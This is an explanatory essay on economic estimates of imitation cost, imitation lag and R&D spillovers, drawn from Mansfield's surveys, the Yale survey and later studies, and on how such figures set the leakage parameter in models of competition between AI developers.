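# Empirical estimates of imitation cost and imitation lag, and their use in AI race models

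## What imitation cost, imitation lag and leakage mean

Imitation cost is what a firm spends to develop and introduce its own version of something that another firm introduced first. Imitation lag is the calendar time between the first firm reaching a level of capability and the second firm reaching it. Economists have measured such quantities since the early 1980s, mostly in manufacturing, because a firm that expects rivals to copy its product cheaply may never develop it. In the 2020s, people began using them in arguments about artificial intelligence, where a few developers compete to build the most capable systems and governments worry about which country's developers are ahead.

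Many of those arguments rest on race models. A race model is a simplified mathematical or computational account of two or more developers advancing towards a goal. Each developer has a starting level of capability and a rule for how that level rises from month to month. Running the model shows who is in front, by how much, and what happens if one developer slows down, for instance to work on safety. The leakage parameter sets how much the follower learns from the leader. If it is zero, the follower advances only through its own research, while at a high value the leader's progress also speeds up the follower, though leakage alone cannot put the follower ahead.

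The modeller has to enter some value for this number, and two models from 2026 give an idea of where modellers currently get it.

Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs competing over AI that can do all human work. One parameter determines whether the technology gap between the blocs tends to close or widen, and so helps determine whether an early lead fades or leads to dominance. For the closing case, Sytsma used the central value from research on how fast corporate research and development (R&D) becomes obsolete, about 15 percent a year. At roughly that rate, a gap halves in five years. Obsolescence is a weak proxy for leakage, though, because a firm's research can lose value when something newer appears, even if no rival learned from it. For the widening case, Sytsma assumed "for simplicity" that a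 quarter of the leader's software speed-up would survive diffusion and imitation. The evidence cited beside that assumption concerns the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, rather than how much of the speed-up survives.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading and a following country to see how long a pause the leader could risk. In the baseline, leakage closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month, which on its own would halve the gap in about six and a half months. Gan worked backwards to that figure from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, the group judged that China trails the United States by four to eight months and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan labels the resulting share of progress due to diffusion "model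 implied, not directly measured".

The two parameters are not quite comparable, because Sytsma's describes the technology of whole blocs and includes the follower's own efforts to catch up, while Gan's covers only what flows from the leader. Still, a gap that halves in five years makes for a very different race from one that halves in six months. Even at the fast end of Sytsma's range, 30 percent a year, the half-life is more than two years.

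### Cost, time, lag and catch-up in one example

Alder and Birch are two invented firms. Alder begins research on a new AI system in January 2025, spends $100 million and launches in January 2026. Birch hears in September 2025 that Alder's project is working, starts its own, spends $60 million and launches an equally capable system in May 2026. Alder's January system scores 100 points on some scale of capability, and Alder gains one point a month after that. In May 2026 Alder is at 104 points and Birch is at 100, and Alder then stops improving.

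| Quantity | How it comes out of the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation cost ratio | Birch's $60 million divided by Alder's $100 million | 0.60 |
| Imitation time | Birch's project, from September 2025 to May 2026 | 8 months |
| Imitation lag | Alder reaches 100 points in January 2026, Birch in May 2026 | 4 months |
| Catch-up time | Alder stops at 104 points in May 2026, Birch gets there in May 2027 | 12 months |

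The definitions of imitation cost and imitation time come from the economist Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Imitation cost is the total cost of developing and introducing the imitation: applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the original has a patent, the total also includes the cost of inventing around the patent. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its product goes on sale. Both measures cover only legal imitation, so they exclude stolen designs.

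Imitation time starts when the imitator starts work, so it can differ greatly from the lag. If Birch had waited until January 2027 and then worked at the same speed, its imitation time would still be eight months, but its lag would be twenty. The lag can be much longer than the imitation time if the follower was slow to notice, had no money, or saw no market. In the example, the imitation time is longer than the lag because Birch began before Alder had launched.

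In the last row of the table, Birch starts four months behind and takes twelve months to close the four-point gap, although it had been gaining a point a month, as fast as Alder. It takes that long because most of Birch's speed came from Alder. Suppose Birch's own research yields only 0.06 points a month, and it gains the other 0.94 by learning from Alder. A follower's diffusion share is the part of its current progress that comes from the leader, here 94 percent. The diffusion rate, written δ, is the fraction of the gap that leakage closes each month, here 23.5 percent. Once Alder stops, Birch has less left to learn from it each month. The gap falls from 4 points to about 1.8 after three months, 0.8 after six and 0.3 after nine, and Birch covers much of the last stretch through its own slow research. These figures follow Gan's formula for a follower that had been keeping pace before the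 halt.

Suppose instead that Birch had gained the whole point a month by itself. It would catch up in September 2026, after four months. The two cases can't be distinguished from launch dates alone, which makes it hard to infer a leakage parameter from a measured lag. Catch-up time can even be shorter than the lag. In one of Gan's variants, a follower six months behind that has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because computing power keeps growing and the follower makes the same progress with more of it than the leader had.

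A lag in months also differs from a gap in capability, and one can shrink while the other grows. An essay from about 1990, *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag*, illustrates this with two countries. Country A's technology doubles in capability every five years. In 1970 Country B is where A was in 1950, twenty years behind. By 1990 it is where A was in 1980, only ten years behind. If A's level in 1950 is one unit, the gap is 15 units in 1970 (16 minus 1) and 192 units in 1990 (256 minus 64). B has halved its lag while the absolute gap has grown almost thirteenfold. The ratio between them has fallen from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1, so whether the gap has grown depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Evaluators of AI systems report lags in months, whereas a diffusion rate applies to a gap in capability. Converting between the two requires a scale of capability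 and an estimate of how fast the leader moves along it.

A follower's lag also depends on which frontier it is measured against. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date, while the public frontier counts only released models. Developers keep some of their strongest models in-house for a time, so a follower four months behind the public frontier may be further behind the actual one.

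### Spillover, leakage and absorptive capacity

A spillover is a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, follow the economist Zvi Griliches and distinguish two kinds. A knowledge spillover is an unintended transfer of knowledge between firms, sectors or countries. A rent spillover occurs when a customer buys an improved product for less than the improvement is worth. For example, a hospital that pays $1,000 a month for software that saves it $5,000 receives a rent spillover, but this does not help the software developer's rivals catch up.

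Leakage is the part of a spillover that advances a rival's capability, whether legally or by theft. An estimate of total spillovers will therefore tend to overstate leakage, and the estimate alone does not show by how much.

The word "unintended" does not describe all leakage in AI. Some developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. A rival that builds on one still gains from research it did not pay for, so this counts as leakage even though the leader chose to release the model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify. The follower may well have paid the advertised price for the outputs, but that price covers use of the model and little of the research behind it.

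How much a follower gains also depends on its ability to use outside information. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. As evidence from psychology, they cited students who had learned the programming language Pascal and went on to learn LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms gain related knowledge largely by doing their own R&D. Mansfield similarly reported that countries that spend relatively heavily on R&D in an industry tend to start making its new products sooner, even when the invention came from elsewhere.

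If absorptive capacity works as Cohen and Levinthal describe, a follower that loses research capacity, for example because it can no longer buy chips, also becomes worse at learning from the leader. A model with one fixed leakage parameter leaves out this second loss. Gan's model, for instance, adds the follower's own research and its diffusion from the leader as separate amounts, so cutting the first doesn't change the diffusion rate. It would therefore understate the damage to the follower. The size of this effect among AI developers is an empirical question that an argument about firms in general can't settle.

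Leakage may also affect how much firms spend on research. In an earlier article, *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) assumed that firms do R&D partly to learn from competitors. Under that assumption, spillovers can encourage research, because a firm has to do research to pick up what leaks from its rivals. The traditional view was that spillovers discourage research, since others share the reward. If more leakage might lead the follower to do more research, a modeller who fixes the follower's research effort in advance will miss that effect.

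### Knowing that, knowing how and having the thing

So far "knowledge" has covered several different gains, and they affect cost and lag differently.

The least a follower can learn is that something is possible. Birch learned this in September 2025, when it heard that Alder's project was working. Such news helps a firm decide where to invest and removes some of its doubt, but the firm still has to find a method and pay for the work. The news mostly affects when the follower starts. The leader cannot keep it secret for long, because launching a product shows that the product is possible.

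Know-how is harder to obtain. In the survey behind his definitions, Mansfield found that some products cost at least as much to imitate as they had cost to invent, even though the imitations were no better. In a substantial share of those cases, the innovator had superior know-how from specialised experience in developing and producing related things. Patents do not disclose this know-how, and rivals struggle to get it, at least for a while. Once they do, their own projects cost less and take less time.

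The follower may also obtain the technology itself, as a stolen design or a copy of a model's weights. With Alder's weights and enough chips, Birch could run Alder's model almost at once. Its lag at that level would shrink to the time the theft took, and its cost to a small fraction of Alder's. But Birch would not learn from the weights how to train the next model, and if Alder carried on, Birch would immediately start falling behind again.

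How much an imitator can learn about making a product from having a copy of it varies between industries. According to Mansfield, an imitator could often work out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply and begin production if there were no patent. Engineers can work out a neural network's architecture from its weights, but they can recover much less about the data and training runs that produced it.

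The AI Futures Project mentions three ways Chinese developers gain or could gain from American ones: distilling their models, using algorithms they discovered, and stealing algorithms and models outright. An algorithm gives the follower knowledge of how to build a model, whereas stolen weights are the model itself. Distillation falls between the two, since the follower gets part of the capability without the weights or the leader's training method. A diffusion rate, which closes the same fraction of the gap every month, describes a steady flow of papers, new hires and distilled outputs reasonably well. It describes theft poorly, because a theft can close most of the gap overnight, with no further effect until the next one. The AI Futures Project considers the security of American developers weak enough that China might obtain superhuman systems right after American companies build them. A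 modeller who takes that seriously probably has to include theft as a separate event with its own probability.

Researchers rarely observe leakage directly, so the evidence is fragmentary. Economists have asked firms what imitation cost them, compared the private and social returns to research, traced citations between patents, and tracked engineers as they changed employers. Historians know a fair amount about who copied what in some cases from drugs, semiconductors and Cold War espionage. For AI, the evidence includes what people spent to replicate landmark results and, since 2024, evaluators' measurements of how many months followers trail the leaders.

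## Surveys of firms on the cost and time of imitation, 1981 to 2000

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, and others after him pointed out that a firm may have little or no reason to innovate if rivals can imitate the result for much less than it cost to develop. For almost twenty years, hardly anyone tried to find out whether imitation was that cheap. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, objected that models of innovation sometimes made the opposite assumption and gave the innovator all the benefits, as if nobody would ever imitate the innovation. A race model can make either mistake, by setting its leakage parameter far too high or at zero.

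### Forty-eight products in four industries

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation cost and time in 1981, in *Imitation Costs and Patents*. They picked major firms in the north-eastern United States, more or less at random, from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and then picked 48 products that these firms had recently introduced. The innovating firms reported what each product had cost them and how long it had taken. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so the imitation figures for those come from actual experience. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated how much an imitation would cost and how long it would take.

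On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Both costs included factories and marketing as well as research. The products varied so much that a model using only the 0.65 average would misrepresent many of them. Mansfield reported that the cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of the products, and that the time ratio was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half. Products that were expensive to imitate also tended to be slow to imitate.

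About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, even though the imitator had a finished product to look at. In these cases, the innovator often had know-how that its rivals lacked.

Mansfield traced much of the variation in cost ratios to three features of the product: the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether it was a new use for a material on which another firm held the patent. The research share matters most for AI. An imitator can plausibly skip many of the innovator's failed experiments, but it still has to build a factory.

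Firms still routinely launched products that others could copy for two-thirds of the innovation cost or less. Some counted on other obstacles, such as a rival's lack of a well-known brand. More often, at least in this sample, they expected the product to be profitable even if imitators entered within a few years. A cost ratio around 0.65 therefore did not stop these firms from innovating, though this finding does not cover firms that had already given up.

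The sample omits ideas that firms dropped because rivals would have copied them for, say, a tenth of the cost, since those products never existed to be asked about. Arrow was worried about exactly these ideas. Omitting them is a real weakness because it makes imitation look more expensive than it would be across everything a firm might develop.

Rivals also choose what to imitate, which biases the figures the other way, toward lower costs. In the data Mansfield and his co-authors collected, a low cost ratio seemed to make imitation within four years more likely. The 34 products with actual imitations were therefore probably cheaper to imitate than the average product. Including the other 14 corrects for some of this, but their costs are innovators' estimates of what a rival would have to spend, not recorded figures, and an innovator may well overrate its own head start. Mansfield considered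 the estimates reliable. Nobody knows how large either bias is.

The 48 ratios leave out theft, so where theft is a serious possibility the average overstates what a determined follower would pay.

### How soon rivals find out

Calculating a lag from an imitation time also requires knowing when rivals learn that there is something to imitate. Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year.

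An imitator's lag depends on when it starts as well as how long it takes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an innovator takes 36 months from its first research to launch, and an imitator needs 70 percent as long, about 25 months. If the imitator starts when it hears of the decision, in month 15, it launches in month 40, four months after the innovator. If it waits until a year after the launch, when it understands the product in detail, it starts in month 48 and launches in month 73, 37 months after the innovator. The time ratio is 0.70 in both cases, so a modeller can't work out the lag from the ratio alone.

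These leak times measure only how long information took to reach rivals, who may still have lacked the know-how to use it. Firms can rarely be sure when their rivals learned something, so some of the answers must have been educated guesses.

### The Yale survey and a Swiss repeat

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked less precise questions than Mansfield's team had, but they covered most of American manufacturing rather than a few products. For this study, usually called the Yale survey, they collected answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, a response rate of about 42 percent. Each manager described what was typical of the industry and did not have to reveal anything about their own firm. For several kinds of innovation, the managers chose a range for the cost of duplicating a rival's work,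 as a percentage of the rival's R&D cost, and another range for the time. Levin and colleagues asked for the cost and time needed "to have a significant impact on the market", which need not mean matching the original.

In 1988 Najib Harabi surveyed 358 firms in Switzerland about the cost and time of imitation. Harabi's *Innovation versus Imitation* reports single medians, whereas Levin and colleagues gave ranges.

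| Innovation | Cost: Levin and colleagues | Cost: Harabi | Time: Levin and colleagues | Time: Harabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 80% | 1–3 years | 2 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 50% | 1–3 years | 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 70% | 1–3 years | 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 40% | 6–12 months | 10 months |

The American figures are for new products and give the range that contained the median industry. The Swiss figures combine products and processes, which differed little in the American data. Mansfield's 0.65 is consistent with these figures, which is some reassurance because his team used a different method. But the Swiss and American surveys asked much the same questions, so they could share the same mistakes.

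Major innovations cost more and took longer to copy than typical ones. In 30 of 127 industries, the median answer for a major patented product was that duplicating it would cost more than the original R&D. In another 12, it was that nobody could duplicate it in time. For a major unpatented product, the median answer was one of these two in only 11 industries, down from 42. A new frontier AI model is closer to a major innovation than to a typical one, and AI developers seem to rely on secrecy much more than on patents. If a modeller has to pick one row, the row for major unpatented products is probably the nearest match.

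Managers within the same industry disagreed so much about the cost of imitation that Levin and colleagues could not find differences between industries at the 1 percent significance level. Their data can't be used to show, for instance, that copying is cheaper in semiconductors than in pumps. They did find differences between industries in imitation time at that level, in every category except typical patented processes. Comparing AI to a particular industry could therefore tell us something about imitation time, but not much about cost.

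Some of the disagreement may have come from the managers' perceptions rather than from real differences. One manager, asked about air and gas compressors, said that large, medium and small ones used fundamentally different technologies and asked which the question meant. Levin and colleagues suggested noting on the questionnaire wherever the answers depended on size. The manager returned it without any notes.

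Managers thought patents did little to protect guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, yet duplicating these products was very expensive whether or not they were patented. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the products' complexity, which makes it costly to work out how they function by taking them apart. This may be the survey finding closest to the case of AI, although a customer who uses a model over the internet has no product to take apart.

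In the median industry, managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and six to ten could duplicate a typical one. Harabi's medians were lower, at three firms for a major innovation and five or six for a typical one. The cost ratios describe what these capable firms would pay. A firm without the staff or equipment would pay more or fail, so a modeller who applies 0.65 to every country or company that might want to catch up is extending the ratio well beyond the firms the managers had in mind.

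The economist Richard Gilbert, commenting on the Yale survey when it appeared, pointed out that it omitted competitors that had failed. The sample also excluded firms without publicly traded securities, and therefore many start-ups. As a result, the survey over-represents established firms.

### How firms learn what a rival has done

Levin and colleagues also asked the managers to rate seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, independent R&D had the highest average rating, 5.0, followed by reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works) at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the rival's researchers, reading publications or attending technical meetings, and reading patents each averaged between 4.0 and 4.1. Conversations with the rival's employees had the lowest average, 3.6.

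One manager who had tested the questionnaire explained why a firm might learn about a rival by doing its own research. Working out what a competitor has done, the manager said, can also help the firm's research in areas where it isn't imitating anyone. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, but it makes leakage harder to measure. A follower may learn from a launch that something is possible, then spend a year finding out how, and its accounts will show only its own research. Anyone building a model that divides progress between the follower's own work and what flows from the leader has to decide how to count that year.

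Reverse engineering scored 4.1 for production processes, compared with 4.8 for products. Anyone can buy a competitor's product, but the process stays inside the factory. In 43 of the 130 industries, people were the best source of information on new processes. In those industries, hiring a rival's researchers averaged 5.1 and talking to its employees averaged 4.8. Training an AI model looks more like a process than a product in this respect, because customers see what the model can do while the methods and data remain with the developer. If the comparison holds, rivals learn less from a released model than they would from a released machine, and more from the people who built the model.

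On a seven-point scale, managers rated secrecy 4.3 for protecting processes and 3.6 for protecting products. They rated being first higher, at 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products. Levin and colleagues found almost no connection between the value of a head start and the cost or time of duplication. A head start can therefore be valuable even when copying is quick and cheap.

Zvi Griliches, who also commented on the survey, doubted whether one manager's score of five meant the same as another's four or six. When he analyzed the answers on protection, he found that those about patents differed clearly between industries, but most of the others barely did. The ranking of the channels may still hold, since each manager rated all seven, but a gap of 0.2 between two of them is probably too small to interpret.

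Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, tried to improve on the seven-point scale. In 1994, in what is known as the Carnegie Mellon survey, they asked 1,478 industrial laboratories in the United States what percentage of their recent innovations each kind of protection had effectively protected. The percentages are easier to interpret than a score out of seven, but they give trivial and vital innovations equal weight. Cohen and colleagues noted that a tenth of a firm's innovations might account for nine-tenths of their value.

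In most industries, firms relied most on secrecy and lead time and least on patents. They also seemed to use secrecy to protect products much more than they had at the time of the Yale survey. The two surveys used different scales, so the comparison is inexact, but if the shift was real, rivals in 1994 had less information to work with than rivals ten years earlier. Leakage depends partly on what the leader does to prevent it, so an estimate of leakage made while firms publish freely will be too high once they stop.

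Firms often combined kinds of protection. A chemical company might patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret, or a firm might rely on secrecy before launch and on its head start afterwards. A follower facing such a combination can copy part of an innovation long before it can copy the rest.

### How much difference patents make

Much of this research was done to study patents, which turned out to matter less than many people had assumed. Rivals had imitated 60 percent of the patented, successful products in the 1981 sample within four years of launch. By the firms' median estimate, a patent had raised the cost of imitating a product by 11 percent. For products without a patent, they estimated that one would have added about 6 percent.

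Patents added less than 20 percent to the imitation cost of 23 of the 33 products for which Mansfield gave figures, but at least doubled it for six. The firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. In two cases, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to disclose something that it was able to keep secret.

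Drugs account for much of the effect of patents on imitation. According to Mansfield, patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of about 30 percent in drugs, 10 percent in chemicals, and 7 percent in electronics and machinery. New drugs were often easy to copy, so patents were their main protection. The firms thought that they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection. Excluding drugs, the share was less than a quarter.

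Levin and colleagues estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by 40 percentage points for drugs, 25 to 30 points for chemicals, and 7 to 15 points for major electronics products. They considered this consistent with Mansfield's 1981 study, whose results they gave as 30 points for drugs, 20 for chemicals, and 7 for electronics. But the study's figure for chemicals is 10. A conversion of units can't explain the difference, because Levin and colleagues repeated the other two numbers unchanged. The 20 looks like a mistake, and 10 fits better with the overall median of 11.

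With the lower figure, the two studies agree less well on chemicals than Levin and colleagues thought. The studies also measure the increase differently. Mansfield's 30 percent is an increase in the imitation cost itself, so if an imitation costs 65 percent as much as the original, it adds only about 20 percentage points to that ratio. Levin and colleagues measured against R&D cost alone, and the same sum is a larger percentage of R&D cost than of the full cost of bringing a product to market. These two differences have opposite effects on the comparison, so the close match in some industries may be partly luck.

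To calculate averages, Levin and colleagues also had to assign arbitrary numbers to two of the survey's answers. They treated "more than 100 percent" as 112.5 percent and "timely duplication not possible" as 137.5 percent. The second number isn't a real imitation cost, because it stands for innovations that nobody could copy in time, but it is hard to say what would have been better.

Both studies rank drugs highest and electronics lowest, and that ranking seems reliable. For a technology whose developers depend little on patents, the figures for unpatented innovations are the relevant ones. The choice between patented and unpatented figures matters more for major innovations than for typical electronics products.

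### Some imitators are better at it than others

A cost ratio describes both an innovator and an imitator. To study differences between imitators, Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, compared 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of similar size in the same industries (chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and instruments). Each firm reported the average time and money it had spent on new products introduced between 1975 and 1985, with separate figures for products that used its own technology and those that used outside technology.

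The Japanese firms needed about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money when the technology came from outside than when it was their own. The American firms took almost as long and spent almost as much on outside technology as on their own. There was no significant difference between the countries when firms used their own technology, so the Japanese advantage seems to have been in using technology developed by others.

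These figures compare each firm with itself and leave out the original innovator's spending, so they are not strictly imitation cost ratios. They are still a useful approximation, because many of the products based on outside technology imitated others in important respects. The ratio is about 0.5 for one group of followers and nearly 1 for the other, in the same industries and decade.

Part of the explanation was that, once firms had developed a product, the Japanese ones more often made significant technical changes to what they were imitating and cut its production cost substantially. American firms were more inclined to spend on marketing. Using outside technology cut Japanese firms' costs between the end of development and launch by more than half, but saved American firms almost nothing at that stage.

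A follower can also benefit from starting late. Mansfield found that it took about 12 years, on average, for half of the major potential users in ten American industries to begin using industrial robots, and about eight years in four Japanese industries. In his model, Japan's later start accounted for the whole difference, because its firms could use experience from the United States and elsewhere. Buying and using robots is easier than imitating a robot maker, but in both cases a follower may move quickly because it started when there was more to learn from, even if it is not especially good at learning.

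The article also contains an unplanned test of how well managers can judge their competitors. Mansfield asked a separate sample of 50 Japanese and 75 American firms how long innovation took in each country. In electrical equipment, the American firms thought Americans took 3 percent longer than the Japanese, while the Japanese firms thought Americans took 42 percent longer. In instruments, the American firms thought there was no difference, while the Japanese firms thought Americans took 38 percent longer. The firms had reasonably precise data about themselves but sometimes had to rely on their executives' best judgment about rivals.

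The two groups differ by almost 40 points, though both are well informed and are describing the same industry. The answers in the Yale and Swiss surveys depend on the same kind of judgment, as do the 1981 estimates for 14 products. Averaging over many firms may cancel out errors in both directions, but it won't help if everyone misjudges in the same direction how hard their work is to copy. Mansfield's comparison of the 60 firms avoids this problem because each firm reported only on its own projects.

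### Factories, marketing and computing power

The surveys also include costs that AI developers don't have in the same form. Mansfield broke down what 100 Japanese and American firms spent on a new product introduced in 1985.

| Stage | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 14% | 18% |
| Product specifications | 7% | 8% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 16% | 17% |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 44% | 23% |
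| Manufacturing start-up | 10% | 17% |
| Marketing start-up | 8% | 17% |

For the American firms, the first three stages made up 43 percent of the total, and preparing to make and sell the product made up the other 57 percent. An AI developer spends money on researchers, data, and computing power for experiments and training. It also needs chips to serve its customers, but it can run successive models on the same chips, whereas a chemical firm may need a new plant for a new product.

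This makes it hard to say what a ratio of 0.65 would mean for AI. Suppose an innovator spends $100 million in the American proportions, and an imitator spends $65 million. If the imitator saves nothing on manufacturing and marketing, it pays $57 million for those and only $8 million for development, compared with the innovator's $43 million. Its cost ratio for development alone is 0.19. If it saves the same proportion at every stage, the ratio for development is 0.65. The ratio could be higher if the imitator saves mostly on manufacturing and marketing.

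Actual imitation costs were probably closer to the upper figure than the lower one. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, managers in the median industry put the cost of duplicating a major unpatented product at 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's R&D cost. If some managers included tooling in the cost of duplication, though, their answers would be too high. Settling this would require a survey that broke down both the innovator's and the imitator's spending by stage.

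The difference is large enough to matter in a race model. If a developer's progress is proportional to its spending, which is a crude assumption, a follower that keeps pace at 65 percent of the leader's cost gets about a third of its progress from the leader, and one that keeps pace at 19 percent gets about four-fifths. For Birch to get 94 percent of its progress from Alder, as in the example, it would have to keep pace on 6 percent of Alder's spending. Few managers in these surveys described anything close to that. Even for typical unpatented products, the cheapest kind to copy, the median answer put the cost of copying below 25 percent of the innovator's cost in only 9 of 127 industries.

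Proportional progress is a strong assumption, since doubling a research budget rarely doubles the results. AI adds a complication because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling quickly. A follower that trains a comparable model a year later would spend less even if it had learned nothing from the leader. Calculating an imitation cost ratio for AI with Mansfield's method would attribute that saving to imitation.

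## Private and social returns to research as a measure of total spillovers

Economists measure the total spillovers from research by comparing its private and social rates of return. The private rate of return is the yearly return that a firm earns on its investment in an innovation. The social rate of return is what society as a whole earns on the same investment, counting the firm, its customers, its imitators and anyone else affected. A large gap between the two means that much of the benefit went to people who did not pay for the research. The gap includes leakage to rivals but does not separate it from other spillovers, such as benefits to customers.

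### Seventeen innovations, then forty more

Until the 1970s, economists had estimated social returns only for agricultural research, such as the development of hybrid corn. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977), in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*, made the first estimates for industry. They studied 17 innovations in fields including machine tools, paper, construction and household cleaners, most of them routine improvements rather than breakthroughs.

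Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, explained the method with the case of a new metal for household appliances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the metal lets appliance makers cut their price from $500 to $490, and that they then sell 2 million appliances a year. People who would have bought one anyway save $10 each. Others buy only because of the lower price, and they gain less than $10. On a supply and demand diagram, the total is the area under the demand curve between the old price and the new one:

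(P₁ − P₂) × Q₂ × (1 − ½Kn)

P₁ and P₂ are the old and new prices, Q₂ is the quantity sold at the new price, K is the price cut as a fraction of the new price, and n is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If n is 1, buyers gain $19.8 million a year. For most of the real innovations, K was so small that the price cut multiplied by sales approximated the buyers' gain well enough.

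The metal maker's profit, say $10 million, also counts as a social benefit, because appliance makers hand over that money without using up any resources. Mansfield's group then subtracted the profits that firms would have made on the older metal, say $3 million, and added the profits of firms that imitated the new one, say $2 million. The social benefit for the year comes to $28.8 million, of which imitators receive about 7 percent.

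The group repeated this for every year from the start of the project and deducted the costs. The social rate of return is the interest rate i at which the yearly net benefits, B, add up to zero:

B₀ + B₁/(1+i) + B₂/(1+i)² + … + Bₙ/(1+i)ⁿ = 0

For the private rate, they used the innovator's own cash flow in the same formula.

To account for failed projects, the group scaled up each innovator's research spending to include its average spending on projects that never reached the market, and added what other organisations had spent on failed attempts at the same innovation. These estimates were rough, but the results barely changed when the group assumed that society had spent ten times as much on research and twice as much on development, because R&D was often a small part of the cost of a launch.

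For one product, another firm was already developing much the same thing and later succeeded. The group counted the benefits only up to the date when the second version appeared, since society would have had the product by then anyway. The same reasoning applies to AI developers working towards the same capability. If the leader's closest rival would have got there four months later without the leader's help, this method credits the leader with four months of benefits.

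The National Science Foundation, which had paid for the study, commissioned two consulting firms to repeat it with 20 innovations each. Mansfield gives the medians from all three studies.

| Study | Innovations | Median private return | Median social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | 17 | 25% | 56% |
| Nathan Associates | 20 | 36% | 70% |
| Foster Associates | 20 | 24% | 99% |

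The private medians are fairly close, but the social medians differ by more than 40 percentage points. Mansfield's group also obtained records from one of America's largest firms, which had tracked the profits from its innovations from 1960 to 1972. The firm's average private return was 19 percent, and the social return was at least about double that. These figures are a useful check because they cover the firm's total investment in innovation, including failures.

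The researchers chose the 17 innovations at random from the recent innovations of firms that agreed to cooperate. Many had low or negative private returns, yet their social returns tended to be high. But some firms refused to take part because the data were too sensitive, and Mansfield called the whole body of estimates "very frail reeds on which to base policy conclusions".

The medians also do not show what share of the benefits the innovators kept. Suppose a firm invests $100 million and gets back $125 million a year later, while the benefits to everyone, including the firm, are $156 million. The private return is 25 percent, the social return is 56 percent, and the firm has kept 80 percent of the benefits. If the investment instead yields $25 million a year to the firm and $56 million a year to everyone, both forever, the returns are the same, but the firm keeps only 45 percent of the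 benefits.

Some evidence links the gap between private and social returns to imitation. Mansfield's group found that the gap tended to be wider for more important innovations and for those that competitors could imitate cheaply. Together, these two features explained about two-thirds of the variation in the gap among the product innovations. Whether the innovator had a patent made little or no difference once the group held imitation cost constant. This was still the only systematic test in 1996, and it rested on about 20 innovations.

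Four of the innovations were production processes. Three of them had no apparent effect on prices, so customers gained nothing, but other firms soon copied them at almost no cost and raised their own profits. In these three cases, the gap between private and social returns consisted of leakage to other firms. Processes can therefore leak easily, even though managers in the Yale survey generally thought them easier to keep secret than products.

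### Knowledge gained and business lost

Case studies cover only a few innovations, which researchers have to choose. With data on hundreds of firms, economists can instead test whether a firm does better when other firms do more research. But other firms' research can both help a firm by producing knowledge and hurt it by taking away customers, so a simple comparison would measure only the net effect.

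Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated spillovers from the effects of rivalry by measuring how close firms are in technology and how close they are in the market. Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields in similar proportions. The measure runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical proportions. For example, a firm with half its patents in chips and half in software scores 0.71 against a firm with all its patents in software. They measured closeness in the market the same way, using firms' shares of sales in different industries.

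For each firm, they then added up all other firms' accumulated research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the market. Growth in the first total gives the firm more to learn from, while growth in the second means stronger competition. A boom in demand could raise both a firm's productivity and its neighbours' research, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lead firms to do more research for reasons largely unrelated to demand.

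With data on 705 American firms up to 2001, they estimated a social return of 55.0 percent and a private return of 20.7 percent. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms, and arrived at 57.7 and 13.6 percent:

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

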